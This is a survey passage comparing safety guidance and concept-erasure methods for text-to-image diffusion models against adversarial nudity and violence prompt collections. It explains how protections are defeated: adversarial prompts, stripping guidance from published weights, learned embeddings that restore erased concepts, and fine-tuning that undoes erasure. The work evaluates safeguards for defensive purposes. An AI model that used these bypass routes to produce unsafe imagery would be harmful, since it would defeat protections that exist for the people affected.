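I2P measures how safeguards perform when nobody is trying to defeat them. For adversarial prompts, papers on negative guidance mostly use the same four collections: Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiff (also called UnlearnAtk) and MMA-Diffusion. Most of these prompts concern nudity, though Ring-A-Bell also has violent ones. The results differ greatly from those on I2P. A negative prompt and SLD's Medium setting were within two points of each other on I2P, but they are more than 70 points apart on one of these collections.

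### Nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4

*Concept Removal Guidance* reports one of the widest comparisons. The researchers generated images in 50 steps and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet gave the image a nudity score above 0.6. The table shows attack success rates for the first of three Ring-A-Bell sets and for the other collections.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
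|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| SLD Medium | 95.6% | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
| SLD Strong | 92.6% | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% |
| SLD Max | 78.9% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| SAFREE | 50.5% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 32.6% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% |
| TraSCE | 16.8% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 49.0% |
| Negative prompt with a fixed weight | 21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% |
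| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| Concept removal guidance | 1.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% |

SLD's Medium setting, the default in the released software, gave no measurable protection. Its rate was 1 to 5 points higher than the unprotected model's on five of the six sets, including all three from Ring-A-Bell, though the difference is probably due to chance.

Concept removal guidance had the lowest rate on every prompt set except MMA-Diffusion, where dynamic negative guidance did slightly better. MACE, which edits the model's weights, also did slightly better there, at 12.7%. The Ring-A-Bell rates are consistent with a set of 95 prompts, which would make the 1.1% a single failure. With so few prompts, a true rate of 5% is plausible, and the one-point difference between the fixed negative prompt and dynamic negative guidance is too small to show that either is better.

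The result for dynamic negative guidance depends heavily on its temperature, which is 1.5 in this table. On MMA-Diffusion, its rate was 73% at a temperature of 0.5 but 8% at 2.0, which is half the rate of concept removal guidance. On P4D, it still did worse than concept removal guidance at 2.0 (13% compared with 3%).

The choice of sampler also affected the results. The main test used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. With a deterministic sampler, TraSCE's rate on P4D fell from 29% to 14%, while the fixed negative prompt's rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45% to 60%. Concept removal guidance changed less, and its rate on MMA-Diffusion improved to 10%.

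### Newer models and violence

The same researchers repeated part of the nudity test on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.

| Safeguard | SDXL, P4D | SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | SD 3, P4D | SD 3, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 44.0% | 67.5% | 48.6% |
| SAFREE | 43.7% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 13.1% |
| Negative prompt with a fixed weight | 20.5% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 14.6% | 2.9% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
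| Concept removal guidance | 6.0% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

With every safeguard in the table, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced nudity less often on the newer models than on the older one. Even without a safeguard, they did so only about half as often. Both newer models use more than one text encoder, and wording that gets past one encoder may not get past the others. The lower rates therefore partly reflect how poorly old prompts transfer to new models.

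However, the fixed negative prompt removed a larger share of the successful MMA-Diffusion attacks on the newer models, more than 80% compared with about half on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Concept removal guidance also had a smaller lead on the newer models. On UnlearnDiff with Stable Diffusion XL, its rate was 7.7%, compared with 9.9% for dynamic negative guidance.

Violence was harder to suppress. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 ran without a safeguard, Q16 flagged 96–99% of its images from three violent Ring-A-Bell sets. The fixed negative prompt lowered this to 63–76%, SAFREE to 61–74%, TraSCE to 54–68%, dynamic negative guidance to 35–40% and concept removal guidance to 25–30%. Some of the remaining flags may be false alarms. Violence also covers many kinds of scene, while the safety concept in this test had only five terms, all about blood, wounds and weapons.

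There is little evidence on few-step models. Na and colleagues tested their embedding guidance on LCM, which generates an image in four steps, with violent Ring-A-Bell prompts. The share of images that GPT-4o classified as unsafe fell from 98% to 20% at the strictest threshold. The images also changed a lot, with a perceptual similarity to the originals of only 0.48.

### The same method in different tables

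*Decoupled Safety Control* reports much better results for SLD on Ring-A-Bell. Its rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD with decoupled safety control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE with decoupled safety control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

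Both comparisons used the same model, number of steps and NudeNet threshold (0.6), and the main test in each used a sampler that adds fresh noise. But *Decoupled Safety Control* used a different set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, a curated subset of 79 that produced nudity less often even without a safeguard.

The table doesn't give SLD's setting, but the results on MMA-Diffusion suggest it was near Max. SLD's 88.1% there is close to the 88.5% for Max in the other table, and the two papers also nearly agree on the unprotected model (96% and 95%) and on SAFREE (60% and 61%). If so, the choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap between 48% and 79% on Ring-A-Bell.

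Adding two more papers makes the disagreement larger. All four tested nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

| Source | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | – | 11.4% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7% | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| *Concept Removal Guidance*, first set | 92.6% | 78.9–95.6% | 50.5% |
| Na and colleagues | 92% | 24% | 64% |

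SAFREE's rate ranges from 11% in the paper that introduced it to 64% elsewhere. SLD is clearly worse than SAFREE in two of the papers and clearly better in the last.

Differences between the prompts can't easily explain that reversal. The unprotected model failed about equally often in the last two rows, so the prompts were probably similarly difficult. The detector is also an unlikely explanation. Na and colleagues count an image as unsafe if NudeNet labels any region as nudity. That rule is probably stricter than requiring a score above 0.6, so it should make SLD look worse. They also used a deterministic sampler, but changing the sampler in *Concept Removal Guidance* moved rates by at most about 15 points, while the gap for SLD is at least 55 points.

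That leaves how each team configured SLD. In Na and colleagues' test, SLD changed the images more than SAFREE did (similarity to the originals was 0.65 for SLD and 0.73 for SAFREE), so it evidently intervened strongly. A safety concept limited to nudity could have had a similar effect on the attack success rate.

### Why the negative prompt beat safe latent diffusion

The original I2P test gave the negative prompt and SLD the same list of 20 terms, and the negative prompt did worse than SLD's Strong and Max settings. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, the negative prompt beat even Max by a wide margin on every collection.

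The two methods probably didn't receive the same text this time. The negative prompt contained seven terms, all about nudity or sexual content. *Concept Removal Guidance* names SLD's settings but not its safety concept. In the main comparison, SAFREE and TraSCE ran with the terms from their own papers, so SLD most likely ran with its own default list, which is much broader.

The formulas support this explanation. At the same guidance scale, Max subtracts its safety concept more strongly than an ordinary negative prompt does, so with identical text it should suppress nudity at least as well. (The negative prompt in this test is a separate term with a fixed weight, so an unusually large weight could also have contributed.)

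The list of terms alone can make a difference this large. On other sexual prompts, Xiang and colleagues found that 3% of images were harmful when the list contained only the sexual terms, and 49% with the full list. The comparison in *Concept Removal Guidance* is therefore good evidence that SLD's default configuration is weak against these attacks, but not that SLD's formula is worse than a negative prompt.

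Changing the list had a smaller effect on methods that already used terms about nudity. With the seven terms from *Concept Removal Guidance*, SAFREE's rate on P4D fell from 53% to 42%, and TraSCE's rate on MMA-Diffusion fell from 49% to 43%. The eight terms from Grok allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers didn't use test images to select them. With those terms, concept removal guidance still had a much lower rate than dynamic negative guidance on P4D (5% compared with 25%), but a higher rate on MMA-Diffusion (27% compared with 23%).

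### Why guidance fails

Negative guidance subtracts the direction of a named concept, but an adversarial prompt can produce nudity by pushing the latent in a different direction. Suppose the prompt pushes towards nudity with a total strength of 7.5. A safety term of the same strength cancels this push if the directions match. If the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.3, the term removes 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.25, leaves 5.25, and adds a sideways push of about 7.2. The image may then change considerably and still show nudity.

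The same mismatch may also stop an adaptive method from acting at all. In concept removal guidance, the single-step score equals 2·cos − 1 when the directions for the prompt and the concept both have length 1. At a cosine of 0.9 the score is 0.8. At 0.3 it is −0.4, which is below any threshold of zero or more, so the sampler would apply no negative guidance, whereas a fixed weight would have removed part of the push toward the concept. In practice the method adds up scores over many steps, which gives it more chances to detect the concept, but some of those chances come after the composition is set.

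The choice of terms in *Concept Removal Guidance* shows that a mismatch can occur even within one category. The terms with the highest presence scores on images from MMA-Diffusion differed from those for P4D, and a third set scored highest for P4D's male nudity prompts, so no single short text was the best description of all the images.

Terms for the wrong category work much worse. With only the terms for violence, 94% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity, compared with 95% without a safeguard. With only the terms for nudity, 87 to 91% of the violent attacks still succeeded. Applying both corrections in turn worked almost as well on nudity as the nudity terms alone (20.5% compared with 16.4% on MMA-Diffusion) and slightly better on violence than the violence terms alone. Separate corrections therefore seem to avoid most of the interference that a combined list causes.

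Methods that inspect the prompt's words also have little to act on in MMA-Diffusion. This fits SAFREE's results, which are worse on that collection than on the other three in the main comparison.

*Decoupled Safety Control* attributes other failures to the overlap between harmful and harmless content. Its large improvements over SLD and SAFREE suggest that both safeguards already compute useful information that their rules don't fully use.

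### Automatic detectors and human judgement

All the nudity rates above depend on NudeNet. *Decoupled Safety Control* also reports human judgements of the MMA-Diffusion images. Five doctoral students assessed 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had produced them. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, classified the same images.

| Images judged unsafe | NudeNet | Llama Guard 4 | People |
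|---|---|---|---|
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 29.7% | 40.2% | 44.1% |
| SLD + decoupled safety control | 16.9% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 42.3% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE + decoupled safety control | 16.7% | 6.9% | 13.1% |

The two additions ranked in the same order under NudeNet and human judgment, but the size of the gap differed. With SLD, it was 13 points according to NudeNet and 29 according to people. NudeNet also greatly underestimated the rate for SLD with Safety-Guided Flow, which was 30% by its count and 44% when people judged the images. Detector errors evidently affect some methods more than others, so they don't simply cancel in a comparison.

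The error can also favour the new method. On the CoPro prompts, SAFREE averaged 15.3% without the added control and 8.8% with it when scored by the original classifier. When scored by people, the averages were 13.0% and 10.7%, a much smaller improvement.

Chance is less of a concern on the larger collection of 1,000 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for SLD with decoupled safety control runs from 14.7% to 19.2%, well below the interval for SLD with Safety-Guided Flow. These intervals cover variation between prompts in the set, but not NudeNet's errors or the choice of a different set, which caused much larger differences between papers.

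### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Each new method also did best, or nearly best, in the paper that introduced it. No table compares concept removal guidance directly with decoupled safety control. Their MMA-Diffusion rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are almost identical, at 16.4% and 16.7–16.9%, and the baseline results for that test are also close in the two papers. This is weak evidence that the two methods protect this 2022 model about equally well.

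The developers also know the test prompts in advance. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which describes a concept-erasure method for newer flow-matching models, still uses the three Ring-A-Bell sets and 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion. Tuning a safeguard on the same prompts later used to test it can make it look stronger than it is. *Decoupled Safety Control* guards against this by choosing one configuration for each underlying safeguard on separate calibration data and keeping it for every benchmark.

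A more serious limitation is that the prompts in these collections predate concept removal guidance and decoupled safety control, so none were written to defeat either one. A low attack success rate shows that existing prompts now mostly fail, but an attacker who can observe the safeguarded model's output may find new ones that work. Both papers acknowledge that attackers might get around their methods, but neither reports a test with prompts developed against its own safeguard.

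These rates count one outcome per prompt or image, but a user can rerun the same prompt with different starting noise. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of producing an unsafe image, 50 attempts would produce at least one 78% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some prompts never produce an unsafe image and others often do, so the actual figure could be much lower for most prompts and higher for a few.

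## What users and later training do to the protection

The tests described so far vary the prompt but not the model or the safeguard. In practice, users may also run the software themselves or may have trained the model further. Negative guidance is part of the sampling code, so it has no effect on images made with code that lacks it.

### Who runs the sampling code

On a hosted service, the operator runs the sampling code, so users can't change the guidance unless the operator lets them, although they can still try adversarial prompts. When a developer publishes the weights, users run the sampling code themselves and can remove the guidance. They can also lose the protection by accident, for example by moving the model to software that doesn't implement the guidance or by switching to a distilled version in which negative prompts hardly work.

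Operators can also leave out a safeguard. Schramowski and colleagues found that in 2022 Lexica, the source of the I2P prompts, was generating images that Stable Diffusion's output filter would have withheld. The finding concerns an output filter on one site, but negative guidance also depends on the operator choosing to use it.

The hosting service Replicate has offered a version of Schramowski and colleagues' SLD, described there as a model "trained to avoid problematic content". This is misleading because SLD involves no training, so anyone who copied only the weights would get none of the protection.

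In Diffusers, Hugging Face's widely used image-generation library, SLD is a separate pipeline that a user has to choose. Early documentation presented it as an ordinary feature, but the current page, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, marks it as deprecated. The pipeline still works, but the maintainers no longer test it or accept changes to it. It was built for the early Stable Diffusion models, which have a single CLIP text encoder, so operators of newer generators would need another implementation. The pipeline returns the active safety concept with every image, which makes it easier for an operator to disclose what the system suppresses.

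### Erased stable diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* describes a way to build negative guidance into the weights. The method, erased stable diffusion (ESD), starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays frozen, and training changes the other. Each training step works as follows:

1. The edited copy partly denoises an image, with the unwanted concept n as the prompt.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with n as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
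3. Training moves the edited copy's prediction for n towards

ε(∅) − η(ε(n) − ε(∅))

where both predictions come from the frozen copy. This is the familiar negative guidance formula, now used as a training target. The method needs no collection of images, only a text such as "nudity", and the researchers trained for 1,000 steps with one image in each.

Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.20 at one position without a prompt and 0.24 for the unwanted concept. With η = 1, the edited model's training target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If a user then asks for the concept at w = 7.5, and the prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.16 − 0.20) = −0.10. The original model would have given 0.50. The edited model therefore steers away from the concept when a user asks for it, without a separate safety step that someone could leave out.

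The effect depends on which layers the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers ties the erasure to particular words, which suits an artist's name. For nudity, the researchers changed the other layers instead, because the model often draws nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 134 from the edited model, and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

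A larger η erases more but does more damage. The researchers measured the damage by how often a classifier recognised ordinary objects, such as a golf ball or a church, in the edited models' images.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The same tradeoff also appears in autoregressive models, which generate an image as a sequence of tokens. *Obliviate* (2026) uses a negatively guided training target for these models. Stronger guidance generally erased more in all three models tested. It also greatly worsened FID in EMU3-GEN, but Liquid stayed close to its original FID at strengths of 2 to 3.

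Erasing whole objects was less precise. Averaged over ten object classes, the classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78% to 13%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing "church" mostly removed details such as crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of images, down from 74%.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that methods like ESD remain tied to the prompts used in training, so related prompts with different wording can bring the concept back. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* therefore goes too far in claiming that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights. Erasure also protects only the edited copy, and the original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were already public. ESD is better suited to a developer who edits a model before its first release, though later training can still undo the edit.

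### Adding guidance to an erased model

Combining erasure with negative guidance may not work better than using either alone, because guidance uses the model's own prediction for the unwanted concept, and erasure changes that prediction. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that many erasure methods redirect prompts about the concept towards something else. The same text in a safety term then no longer describes what the operator wants to avoid.

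With ESD, the safety term can reverse direction. In the example above, the edited model predicts 0.16 for the concept and 0.20 without a prompt, so ε(n) − ε(∅) is −0.04 instead of +0.04. Subtracting it moves the image towards the original concept. If training had made the two predictions equal, the safety term would be zero.

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested such combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased concepts with DUO, which trains the model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. Its setting β controls how closely the edited model stays to the original, so a lower β means stronger erasure. They then added either SLD at its Medium setting or SAFREE, giving each a list of terms for only the relevant category.

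Their remedy replaces these terms with a learned embedding. They collect unsafe images and search for the embedding c that minimises

‖ε − ε(z, c)‖²

averaged over the images and noise levels, where ε is the noise added to an image and ε(z, c) is the erased model's prediction of it. The weights stay fixed. The result is an input that still leads the erased model to the unwanted content, even though no ordinary word may do so. Other researchers had developed this search as an attack on erased models. For nudity, Shin and colleagues used 77 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated, and the search took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

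The table shows the share of images that the detectors classified as safe. NudeNet checked images from 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, and Q16 checked images from 150 I2P prompts for violence.

| Content and β | Erasure alone | + SLD, text | + SLD, learned | + SAFREE, text | + SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Nudity, 500 | 93% | 94% | 98% | 84% | 97% |
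| Nudity, 1000 | 72% | 72% | 99% | 68% | 96% |
| Nudity, 2000 | 44% | 48% | 94% | 57% | 95% |
| Violence, 250 | 61% | 56% | 62% | 54% | 74% |
| Violence, 500 | 75% | 77% | 81% | 79% | 93% |
| Violence, 1000 | 61% | 76% | 88% | 79% | 95% |
| Violence, 2000 | 19% | 58% | 76% | 57% | 83% |

Guidance with ordinary text added little protection against nudity, and SAFREE lowered the share of safe images at two settings, from 72% to 68% (only three images) and from 93% to 84% (eight images). On violence, text guidance helped considerably when the erasure was weak, with SLD raising the safe share from 19% to 58%.

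Shin and colleagues still call the gains on violence marginal because they also consider perceptual similarity to the original model's images. The weakest erasure with SLD produced 58% safe images at a similarity of 0.83. The next stronger erasure setting without SLD produced 61% at 0.82, so an operator could get about the same result without SLD. For nudity, stronger erasure alone was clearly better, with 72% safe images at 0.77, compared with 48% at 0.78 for weaker erasure with SLD.

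The learned embedding also changed the images more. At β = 1000, adding it to SLD raised the share of safe images for nudity from 72% to 99% but lowered similarity from 0.74 to 0.63. Part of that loss is desirable, because the original images often contained the nudity the safeguard was meant to remove. For violence, the learned embedding with SLD gave more safe images than erasure alone, at a higher similarity (88% at 0.69 versus 75% at 0.63). For nudity, the advantage at equal similarity was smaller. Still, the combination reached 98 to 100% safe images at the three stronger erasure settings, while erasure alone never exceeded 93%.

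These results fit the explanation that the erased model no longer connects the text with the concept, but they don't prove it, because the comparison doesn't include the same SLD and SAFREE settings on the unedited model. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, SLD's Medium setting gave no measurable protection against Ring-A-Bell prompts even without erasure, so its failure here may have little to do with DUO. Even on an unedited model, the learned embedding might work better than text because it describes the images more precisely.

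An embedding learned from one erased model also worked on versions with stronger or weaker erasure, where 91 to 100% of images for the nudity prompts were safe. When Shin and colleagues used the embedding as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, it produced a harmful image. An operator who publishes the embedding as part of a safeguard would therefore also publish a working unsafe prompt, but on a hosted service the operator can keep it private.

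Filtering the training data seems to combine better with guidance. In the country experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, the two together reduced nudity more than either alone. The filtering hadn't changed the text encoder, and the model could still generate nudity, so it probably retained enough of the concept for guidance to subtract. They advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data because guidance can't steer a model away from a concept it hasn't learned.

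### Harmless training after erasure

Users often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own images to teach it a style, a character or a product. This changes the weights, so it can undo the erasure of a concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested this with seven erasure methods in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. If they had erased 100 celebrities, for example, they trained it on pictures of other celebrities.

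The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns show how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrities or objects. The last column shows how often Q16 flagged images from I2P prompts that had at least a 70% chance of producing inappropriate content. Lower is better in every column.

| Erasure method | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
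|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The table omits the seventh method, SDD, which left the model unable to generate any usable images in the test on unsafe content.

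UCE was the most stable method. It calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that a celebrity's name, for example, leads to the same result as "a person". But Q16 flagged 65% of its images for unsafe prompts even before fine-tuning, so it had little protection to lose. MACE gave the best result on unsafe content, although Q16 still flagged 32% of its images after fine-tuning.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model can produce an erased concept when the user asks for something else. In one example, a prompt for an airplane produced a car, the erased concept. If nudity returned this way, it could appear in response to a harmless request.

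They explain the return of erased concepts with a simplified model in which the noise prediction is a matrix multiplied by the noisy image. Erasure sets this matrix to zero in the directions that represent the concept. They conclude that some of the concept must return whenever the new training affects directions that overlap with these.

The proof doesn't establish that further training brings an erased concept back. The model predicts zero noise in an erased direction, which is wrong for any noisy image, so training on any pictures will change the weights there. But if the new pictures don't vary in that direction, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, and the concept stays erased. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the proof.

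Celebrities are fairly similar to one another, so it is also useful to test training images that are less related to the erased concept. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased unsafe content from a model with ESD and then trained it on up to 848 Pokémon pictures. They compared changing all the weights with training a LoRA adapter.

| Erasure → later training | Unsafe images, before → after | Images with nudity, before → after |
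|---|---|---|
| All weights → all weights | 9.2% → 13.6% | 1.8% → 2.9% |
| All weights → adapter | 9.2% → 8.9% | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| Adapter → adapter | 3.9% → 20.0% | 0.7% → 5.8% |

The erasure that worked best at first also weakened the most. Unsafe images increased early in the Pokémon training, before the model had picked up the style. Kim and colleagues also subtracted the changes made by this training from the original model, and the resulting model produced less nudity. This suggests that the training's changes were partly the opposite of the safety adapter's.

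Their remedy is to detach the safety adapter before fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards, so that the new training does not undo its protection. This suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company controls both steps. If the weights are published, users can leave the adapter off, just as they can with negative guidance.

UCE was stable in the tests of harmless training, but it may not withstand a user who trains the model to restore an erased concept. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), a small amount of such training brought back objects that ESD and UCE had erased.

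### Custom training and negative guidance

These fine-tuning experiments tested protection stored in the weights. They didn't measure whether custom training weakens SLD or a negative prompt, which are applied during sampling, and the erasure results don't carry over directly. Fine-tuning doesn't change the sampling code, but it can make unsafe content more common or change what the model predicts for the safety concept, so that the same guidance settings remove less.

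The closest evidence is Brack and colleagues' I2P test, which included a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualised images. A negative prompt reduced the share of inappropriate images by 43% on this model and by 58% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while semantic guidance reduced it by about two thirds on both. The tuning may therefore have weakened the negative prompt's effect, but the test didn't compare the tuned model with its own earlier weights, and the result may not apply to training on harmless images. Measuring the effect of harmless training would require running the same prompts, with the same guidance settings, on one model before and after that training.
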